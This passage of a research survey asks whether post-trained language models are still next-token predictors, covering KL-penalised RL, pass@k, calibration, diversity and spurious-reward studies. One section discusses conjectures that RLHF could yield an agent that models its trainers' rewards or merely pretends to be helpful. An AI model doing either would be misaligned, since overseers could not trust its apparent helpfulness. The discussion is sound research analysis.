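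$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore reinforces a false step in a solution that later recovers as much as the step that corrected it, and discourages a sound opening to a failed solution as much as the error that made it fail. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

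Leaving aside some safeguards against large updates, the weights move in the direction

$$\sum_{i} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid \text{prompt},\, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

where $\nabla$ marks the change in the weights that would most increase what follows it. Pretraining moves the weights along a sum of the same form, with every $A_i$ equal to 1 and with human text in place of the model's answers. This probably explains part of the disagreement over the phrase "next-token predictor". The arithmetic at each token is nearly the same in both stages, so an engineer looking at the code can reasonably see continuity. The difference lies in the weight on each token and the source of the text, and those determine which probabilities count as ideal.

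### The penalty as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reinterprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility accounts for some evidence, and rescales. Here the reference model is the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the weight of the evidence. For instance, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, then the optimum is exactly the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

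Somebody could instead filter the reference model's output and leave the model unchanged. They would ask it repeatedly for the end of the joke, keep every clean ending, and keep a swearing ending only 13.5 per cent of the time. The surviving endings would have probabilities of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25, the same as the trained model at $\beta = 0.5$. Korbak and colleagues describe training and filtering as two ways of approximating one target, much as statisticians can either fit a formula to a distribution or draw samples from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) likewise counts reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way of conditioning a model.

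On this view, the trained model still predicts text, but text from a world in which a certain condition holds. The penalty matters, however, because without it any mixture of the two clean punchlines earns the full reward. A model that always told the second one would score as well as a model that kept the 2:1 odds. If the first punchline scored 1.01, the only optimal model would tell it every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite earlier studies in which training for reward alone made translations, summaries and dialogue less fluent and varied. Better rewards would not prevent the collapse, and they argue that nobody would want a language model that could write only the top-scoring text, even if that text really were the best.

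"RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference" also suggests that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It argues that maximizing reward without the KL term degrades the model, and that a related method, which minimizes a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the usual one. The argument is strong for the tasks the paper considers, such as avoiding offensive text, where variety is valuable, but weaker for a mathematics problem, where a model that always gives the same correct proof has not obviously failed. Many recipes for checkable tasks now use a very small KL penalty or none, and the Bayesian formula then gives little or no indication of where training should end.

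A penalty that is merely weak causes a different problem, because a small error in the reward model can decide which answer the trained model gives. At $\beta = 0.5$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 1.2, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it multiplies them by about 22,000. The result is still conditioning in the formal sense, but the evidence is so strong that the prior hardly matters among answers with different scores, and behaviour can change drastically. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer a probability of one in a billion, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimum gives it a probability of about one third.

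Training might never find such an answer, since the model would have to write it by chance before any reward could strengthen it. Pass@k studies try to measure this limit. The theorem describes only where training would end if it ran to the optimum and the network could represent $\pi^*$. Partway through training, a model might not keep the 2:1 odds between the clean punchlines, because its updates depend on which endings it happened to sample.

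Hubinger and colleagues suspect that stopping early acts as an implicit penalty. They cite experiments in which an explicit penalty let a model get more reward from the reward model at the same distance from the reference, but didn't improve true quality. They don't believe the formal result carries over to implicit penalties, though, and they regard mode collapse, the tendency of a tuned model to settle on a few successful kinds of answer, as a sign that real training departs from that result. They trace mode collapse to the direction of the divergence. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything people write, so the model spreads its probability widely. RLHF penalizes it for writing things people would not approve of, and the model can avoid that penalty by writing only a few things.

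### When the same optimum gives different models

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contains a second equivalence theorem, between offline and online methods of learning from comparisons. Offline methods such as DPO train the language model on a fixed set of pairs. Online methods first train a reward model on those pairs, then have the language model write new answers and train it on the reward model's scores. The online route seems wasteful because the raters' choices are the only information about human preferences, and a reward model can lose some of that information but can't add to it.

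Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes end at the same model if training finds the exact optimum and reward models and language models can express the same set of scoring rules. The simplest version of the proof also leaves out the reference model, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The routes agree because a language model can itself serve as a reward model, scoring an answer by the logarithm of its probability. Both routes then look for the scoring rule that makes the raters' choices most likely, though the online route does so less directly. The likelihood in the paper's title is therefore the likelihood of preferences, so the theorem does not support the idea that RLHF is really next-token prediction.

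In practice, offline and online training gave different results. In a revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Pythia models learned to summarize posts, and GPT-4o compared their summaries with ones written by people. The model with 1.4 billion weights won 49.7 per cent of comparisons after offline training and 56.1 per cent after online training from the same starting point, with the same loss and number of updates. A second offline pass raised the offline model only to 52.2 per cent, while an online round raised it to 59.3 per cent. The model with 2.8 billion weights won 54.9 per cent after offline training and 60.8 per cent after online training.

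Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a fairly simple reward model from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among the language models that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training has to search among all language models. If so, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and online training improved results by about 1 percentage point at most. They also scored summaries by the number of words shared, in order, with a reference text that a judge would have to have memorized, and online training gave no gain.

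The models are small and all the experiments concern summarization, so the explanation may not extend to frontier assistants. Still, two procedures that share an optimum according to the theorem, and that used the same human judgements, produced models that wrote noticeably different summaries. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's behavior from its objective.

### Conditioned predictor or agent

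Even if training did reach $\pi^*$, we could not infer from the theorem how the network produces it. The joke's three endings could come in the right proportions from an unchanged reference model behind a filter, from a network that predicts how a family entertainer would finish the joke, or from one that estimates how raters would score each ending and favours the ones they would like. Their outputs would be identical on this prompt, but only the last would have anything like approval as a proximate aim.

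We also can't learn about a model's mechanisms from the Bayesian formula, because it fits far too many models. The three endings could have any new nonzero probabilities, such as 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. If we define each ending's reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, the new model is exactly the reference model conditioned on that reward. Any fine-tuned model that gives every answer nonzero probability fits the formula in this way, whether later training selected old mechanisms or built new ones. When the reward is specified in advance, the formula does make a prediction, but about the model's probabilities rather than its mechanisms.

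Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements a particular condition on the pretrained distribution, rather than some sort of agent. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and describe two ways it could fail.

RLHF might turn a predictor into an agent in two ways. The first is by reusing abilities the base model already has. People plan ahead, so a base model probably needs some ability to work out what a planner would do in order to predict them. RLHF for helpfulness might at first make the model predict a very helpful agent. Training could then discard everything except the part that searches for helpful actions, and connect that part directly to the output. The second way depends on how much the weights have to store. A prompt supplies the condition for a model's predictions, but after RLHF the weights must store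 that condition, and "what a truly helpful assistant would write" may be complicated to specify. An agent with some simple goal of its own, which works out what the trainers reward and does it, might take less space.

Both stories are conjectures about what training favours, and neither has experimental support. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if a network's starting point strongly constrains what it becomes, since RLHF starts from something they believe is a predictor. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, or keeping a KL penalty, should then help preserve the general predictor. The hypothesis should therefore be less likely to hold for long reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with little or no penalty, than for the RLHF they were discussing in 2023, because the task is narrower and the model is less constrained to stay close to the reference model.

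Even if the hypothesis is true, the model's behaviour could still be uncertain. A reward for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and Hubinger and colleagues note that both would earn the reward. They therefore treat the hypothesis as a claim about how a model generalizes. A conditioned predictor and an agent that agree on every training prompt may behave differently on a new one. The KL penalty does not directly guarantee how the model will behave on new prompts, because developers compute it only on training prompts.

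### Where the stages blur

Developers increasingly mix predicting other people's text with earning rewards for the model's own text, although the formulas suggest a clean division between the two. Even pretraining now sometimes uses multi-token prediction, in which the network also predicts one or more tokens beyond the next one and the developers add those errors to the loss. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, with one extra prediction at each position. The objective is still to predict a fixed document, scored token by token, but it directly rewards the network for information about later text, which ordinary pretraining does only through the loss at later positions.

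Developers now often include instruction data, such as questions with answers and worked solutions, along with other curated material near the end of pretraining, a phase they call mid-training. Lambert's RLHF Book counts this phase among the techniques of post-training, although the training loss is still plain cross-entropy. A model without a separate instruction-tuning stage may therefore have seen many instructions, and calling it a base model hides this.

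Pretraining data also includes text written by AI assistants, since people publish it on the web. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a model may even have to predict its own earlier outputs. A network that learns to predict an RLHF-trained assistant's text learns to reproduce choices that first arose from reward. The reference model $\pi_0$ in the formula for the optimum then reflects other models' rewards. If such a base model gives a clean punchline when prompted with a polite assistant as the speaker, this doesn't show that human writing alone would have taught it to.

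Post-training can also use the pretraining loss to pursue a reward. Developers may sample many answers, discard the low-scoring ones and train the model to predict the rest. If they discarded every swearing punchline in the example, minimizing cross-entropy on the rest would give probabilities of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, which the KL-penalized optimum approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. Every token still has a correct answer, but the reward determines which answers the model learns to predict. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as essentially the same as reinforcement learning, whereas they see ordinary supervised fine-tuning as continuous with pretraining.

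A method that looks like preference optimization can make the same updates, on average, as plain instruction tuning. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a variant of SPIN, which treats a human demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The updates match because the term for the model's own attempts amounts to giving every attempt the same reward, which on average changes nothing.

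Some pretraining methods now use reinforcement learning too. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft proposed reinforcement pre-training, in which a model reads part of an ordinary document, writes out some reasoning and then guesses what comes next. It earns a reward if the guess matches the document. A method from NVIDIA in the same year rewards the reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the actual next token. Both methods use next-token prediction as the checkable task, but they reward a whole chain of reasoning that no document contains.

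Some newer recipes end by training one model to match several specialist models. That model's last training objective may therefore be a form of next-token prediction, in which it predicts what another network that learned from rewards would write.

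## Outputs of base models and assistants compared

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether assistants are still good predictors of text, using two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo. It compared the probabilities that base models and their RLHF-trained descendants gave to the actual next tokens in nine collections of existing text. The collections included Wikipedia, scientific papers, BBC stories newer than the models, instruction data and conversations with chat assistants.

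The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that a model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity than the base models they came from. This is easy to explain for web pages, since developers had stopped training the models on such text. But the RLHF models also did worse on assistant conversations, which resemble what their developers had trained them to produce.

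High perplexity can come from overconfidence alone, even if a model still ranks the possible words in the right order. Li and colleagues therefore also had the Llama 2 models guess the last word of story passages, and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. RLHF raised the average from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-weight model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-weight model. The smaller model's first guess was right 57 per cent of the time after RLHF, down from 68 per cent. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 per cent, so its ranking had worsened mainly on the passages it got wrong anyway.

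To test whether the ability was dormant rather than lost, the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the RLHF models still did worse. This is evidence against the simplest version of layering, in which the old predictor survives intact and a little training restores it. The loss may not be permanent, since longer training might have closed the gap. The test also doesn't establish that reward caused the loss. The instruction tuning before RLHF may have contributed, since a network trained on one narrow kind of text tends to get worse at others, even when the training objective is still next-token prediction.

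### Can a worse predictor still be predicting?

If "objective" means training objective, we should expect a decline in predictive accuracy, because RLHF does not score a model's forecasts of documents and only the KL penalty protects their accuracy. If it means proximate aim, the decline proves less, because a network could aim at accurate prediction and do it badly, just as a forecaster with broken instruments still aims to forecast the weather. But people usually credit a language model with this aim because it predicts so well, and that reason weakens when a model gets better at its job while getting worse at prediction.

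Defenders of the phrase "next-token predictor" can reply that the model now predicts what an assistant would write. Consistent with this, the RLHF models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text they had generated. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own.

Every language model is the best possible predictor of text sampled from its own probabilities, because using any other probabilities would add a KL divergence to the average loss. This holds even for a network with random weights. A model that only ever wrote "the" would have a perplexity of 1 on its own output, the lowest possible. Low perplexity on a model's own output therefore shows that its writing is narrow, not that it is good at prediction.

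The reply is substantial only if the text being predicted exists independently of the model. In instruction tuning, that text is the example answers, and the reply is right. After RLHF, the text might be the writing of helpful assistants in general, but the RLHF models did worse than the base models on the chat collections, which were a rough test of that idea. A defender could fairly object that those conversations came from other assistants with other habits. But if the only text left for the assistant to predict is its own, then "it predicts" no longer distinguishes it from any other system that samples text from a probability distribution.

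Li and colleagues have a different explanation for the confidence. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, such as a request to compare Python with JavaScript, and aligned the answers with software that biologists use for DNA and protein sequences. The RLHF models' answers shared what the researchers call anchor spans, stretches of at least 30 characters that recur at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. Several spans would appear word for word in the same order, with varied text in between. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 per cent of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. The base models' answers had no such shared structure, although the researchers had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model produced a similar overall variety of word sequences.

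On their account, the spans work as an outline. A model that has to write several hundred coherent tokens does better if it can rely on where its answer is going, so it benefits from making its later text predictable. A predictor of documents, however, has to preserve all the uncertainty that documents contain. They suggest that a model of fixed size must therefore trade one ability for the other.

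The recurring spans show that the models' answers follow set courses, but they are weaker evidence of planning, because each stock phrase could instead trigger the next. The trade-off also looks less inevitable for a very large model, which could in principle be narrow in a conversation and broad when it reads a news story.

### Confidence

Calibration is another way to compare an assistant with a predictor. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that the pretrained model was highly calibrated and that post-training reduced its calibration.

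GPT-4's result concerned multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, but instruction-tuned assistants were not.

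Pretraining does not score answers by their meaning, so this calibration needs explaining. The researchers' explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. For example, if a model were 70 per cent confident on questions that it got right 60 per cent of the time, it could do so by making every wording of its most likely answer slightly less probable. Training should make this change as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, roughly how likely it is to give each answer. A model that reasons at length before answering often can't predict this. Base models that wrote out their reasoning were indeed badly calibrated too, so poor calibration can appear without any post-training.

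Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, of which 70 per cent have the answer A and 30 per cent the answer B. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Expected reward is highest if it gives A a probability of 1, although it is then wrong 30 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and a base model that gives A a probability of 0.7, the optimal probability of A is 0.84 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

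Calibration does not show whether a model is still a predictor. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, although instruction tuning is still next-token prediction. One plausible reason is that a network can memorize a small set of examples, and training does not penalize it for being nearly certain about memorized answers. Developers may also be able to restore calibration through reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which cites earlier evidence that right-or-wrong rewards worsen calibration, proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the model's other attempts and for wrong answers that disagree with them. A model trained this way could give well-calibrated answers without having learned to do so by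 predicting anyone's text.

### Variety

People finish a story in many ways, and a good predictor of stories should spread its probability over all of them. Assistants give less varied answers than base models, and different researchers have blamed instruction tuning, preference optimization and the reward step. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) could separate the effects of these stages because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released the weights after each one. The paper sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

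| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Instruction tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, tuned on worked reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, tuned on direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, no earlier tuning | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The numbers are changes as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Think version lost by far the most variety during instruction tuning, when it was still learning to predict text. The example answers came from just two other models, so a narrow range of answers may have been an accurate prediction of similarly narrow training text. Instruct's own instruction tuning started from the tuned Think model and recovered some variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. Reduced variety, like poor calibration, is therefore not a sign that rewards have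 replaced prediction.

The RL-Zero models solved between 49 and 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. They may have kept their variety because the training had not changed them much, so their result is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely affects variety. Think's variety rose slightly after reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so the collapse that theory predicts for an unpenalized optimum need not occur in actual training.

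Some of the lost variety was worthless because it came from mistakes that the models stopped making. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63 per cent of their variety in meaning, yet a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Think's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike, much as the RLHF models in the earlier study varied their wording between fixed spans.

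### How thin is the layer?

The findings so far concern what post-training takes away. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that post-training adds little beyond format, a view they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, a small number of examples should be enough. To test this, they trained a base model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 requests and answers, most of them from internet forums and how-to articles, without reinforcement learning.

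Human judges compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than that of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65 per cent. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues had to choose the best version of LIMA by reading its answers, because versions that predicted text better, as measured by perplexity, did not reliably give better answers, even though this stage of training used only a next-token prediction loss.

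Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a base model with its chat version token by token. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the chat model chose next. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens that ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's size.

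These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. On its own, the base model would have diverged quickly. If agreement at each position were independent, it would reproduce the first 20 tokens of an answer less than 1 per cent of the time, and the true figure is lower because disagreements cluster near the beginning. A single changed token can also redirect everything after it. Once an answer to a dangerous request begins "I cannot", the base model may well predict every remaining word of the refusal, although it would have given the instructions if it had generated the opening itself.

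Lin and colleagues also showed that a prompt can produce much of the change that tuning does. With three example answers and some general instructions in the prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed their tuned counterparts on a varied set of 1,000 requests. This is good evidence that the base models could already produce assistant-like answers, but weaker evidence about abilities that few of those requests tested.

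The kind of test matters when comparing base and chat models. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the output layer of a base model to imitate the chat model. This layer turns the network's final internal state into token probabilities. In Llama 2, this training reproduced all of the chat model's improvement over the base model on tests of toxic and harmful answers, but on average only 58 per cent of its improvement in school maths.

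One of their problems asks for the total price of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added 68, 80 and 55 and gave 203. With the new output layer, it set out the correct steps and got 204, 160 and 330, but added them up to 894. The chat model gave the right answer, 694. When the base model was given the chat model's solution up to that total, its first choice for the next digit was 8, while the chat model's was 6. A count of changed tokens gives that digit the same weight as a "Thank", although the digit determines whether the answer is correct.

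Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, disputed the claim that a few examples are enough. They trained base models on growing sets of worked problems and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the sets grew. They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their solutions using the LIMA researchers' instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time.

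That result weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis, because the judges in the LIMA study may also have been rewarding style. It is weaker evidence that post-training creates reasoning ability, because a model whose accuracy rises with more examples might be learning something new or learning to do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Researchers usually distinguish these possibilities by sampling repeatedly.

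Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the two sides had been using different definitions. They define a task's complexity at a given level of performance as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long one. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, and all three can be compared by the program's length in bits.

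Three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed much larger programs, of about 6 gigabytes, to reach its plateau of 58.4 per cent. After post-training it reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. This suggests that pretraining makes good performance possible, while post-training makes it easy to reach. The gap between SmolLM3's two scores may remain because the best programs were not found, or because post-training had included practice problems from the same source as the test.

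The new definition explains how Raghavendra and colleagues could find steady improvement while others found that a little training produces large gains, since the last few points of accuracy may need far more information than the first fifty. But it can't be used to choose between layering and reshaping, because it measures a program's length and not the work the program does. A few lines of code that put a model through weeks of reinforcement learning would count as a small addition, whatever the training produced inside the network.

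Matching outputs don't show that two models work the same way. A base model with three examples in its prompt and a tuned model with none may write equally good answers, but the base model has to infer its role from the prompt, while the tuned model's weights may hold a permanent representation of that role, or a procedure that the base model lacks. Differences in output can mislead too. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by people or by AI. The answer could be read from the models' internal activity, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. When the models were asked whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training instead repaired several base models' answers. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that post-training had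 destroyed one ability and created another, when it had mainly changed how the models used information they already represented.

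## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers compare a model's pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to find out whether the training gives the model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test, so its pass@1 is 2 per cent. The chance that it fails 256 times in a row is $0.98^{256}$, or about 0.6 per cent, so its pass@256 is about 99 per cent. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model solves half of the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the rest.

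| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 35 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 18% | 51% | 99% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The base model starts to solve more problems than the trained model when each gets 35 attempts per problem. The trained model is still the better choice for a single answer, because it is right more than twenty times as often. But training did not enable the model to solve any new problems, and it left the model unable to solve half of those it could solve before.

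Drawing exactly k answers would make the result depend heavily on luck. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them. They then average this over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the curves of real models cross in this way. For mathematics, they mainly compared base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics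 problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The curves were similar for programming problems and problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
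|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on the other problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly got better at the problems it was training on, while the range of problems it could solve slowly shrank. But the range doesn't always shrink. Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced models with pass@256 between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent on the other problems, and three slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1. These figures are better evidence that training failed to widen the range than that it always narrows it.

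On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model 23, but one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved. A trained model could still solve the same problems by new methods, so the researchers also examined the solutions themselves. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as the base model's own most likely solutions. This test is weak because it covers only two problems, and an average over hundreds of tokens can hide one improbable step on which the answer depends.

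The researchers attribute this to the number of possible texts, which is far too large for a model to explore blindly. During training it mostly writes what pretraining has made likely, and the rewards can only strengthen what it writes. A small KL penalty, which should in theory keep a model close to its reference, did not preserve the range of solvable problems either. The penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

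Distillation did widen the range. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate long solutions written by R1, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues plotted. Distillation uses the next-token loss, so in this comparison, prediction added abilities and reinforcement learning did not. However, the solutions came from a much larger model that had itself been through reinforcement learning. The student therefore learned from text that it would rarely have written, whereas a model in reinforcement learning learns only from its own attempts.

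### Reasoning by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions likelier, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this idea by taking the base model's probability for each whole answer, raising it to the fourth power, and then rescaling. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

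Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers takes account of what can follow each token, unlike the usual method, low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening leads to one continuation with a probability of 0.40, and the second leads to three with probabilities of 0.20 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives the first opening a weight of 0.16 and the second a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so the first becomes more likely. Token-by-token sharpening squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.40 and 0.60, and so favours the second.

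Nobody can list all possible answers and rescale their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program has the model write 192 tokens, then picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns higher probability. It repeats the rewriting and selection several times before moving on to the next 192 tokens. The program never checks an answer or changes the weights.

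| Problems solved at the first attempt | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

The reinforcement learning used only maths problems, which may explain why power sampling did better at programming. Lowering the base model's sampling temperature was enough to produce more than half of the improvement in maths, so comparisons that sample the base model at its ordinary temperature exaggerate how much reinforcement learning has taught it. Power sampling also produced solutions of about the same length as the trained model's, averaging 679 tokens against 671, although the procedure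 doesn't explicitly reward length.

Karan and Du report even larger advantages for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but these are less informative because reinforcement learning had barely improved that model's maths score, from 40.0 to 40.6 per cent, and had made it worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini was also an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model.

The Qwen results are good evidence for layering on these tests, as far as outputs can settle the matter. They show that the base model already gives sound solutions, taken as wholes, a higher probability than most unsound ones. Power sampling exploits this but generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Later work has refined the method; *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for example, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling.

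### Rewards that carry no information

The most surprising evidence for layering comes from training with useless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Change in score, in points |
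|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model had often given | +24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| Any answer set in a box, as the instructions required | +13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the extra 21.4 points must already have been in the model, whether it was skill, memory or a habit of presenting answers in a certain way.

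One possible explanation for the improvement is the model's habit of writing Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training with any of the useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90 per cent or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a share of 90 per cent would have raised overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and a share of 100 per cent would have raised it by 11.5. The habit can therefore explain part of the improvement, but something else must also have changed.

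Random rewards changed the model even though their effects should cancel out. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the change to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. The limit therefore restrains increases in rare tokens more than increases in common ones, so random updates can strengthen what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is.

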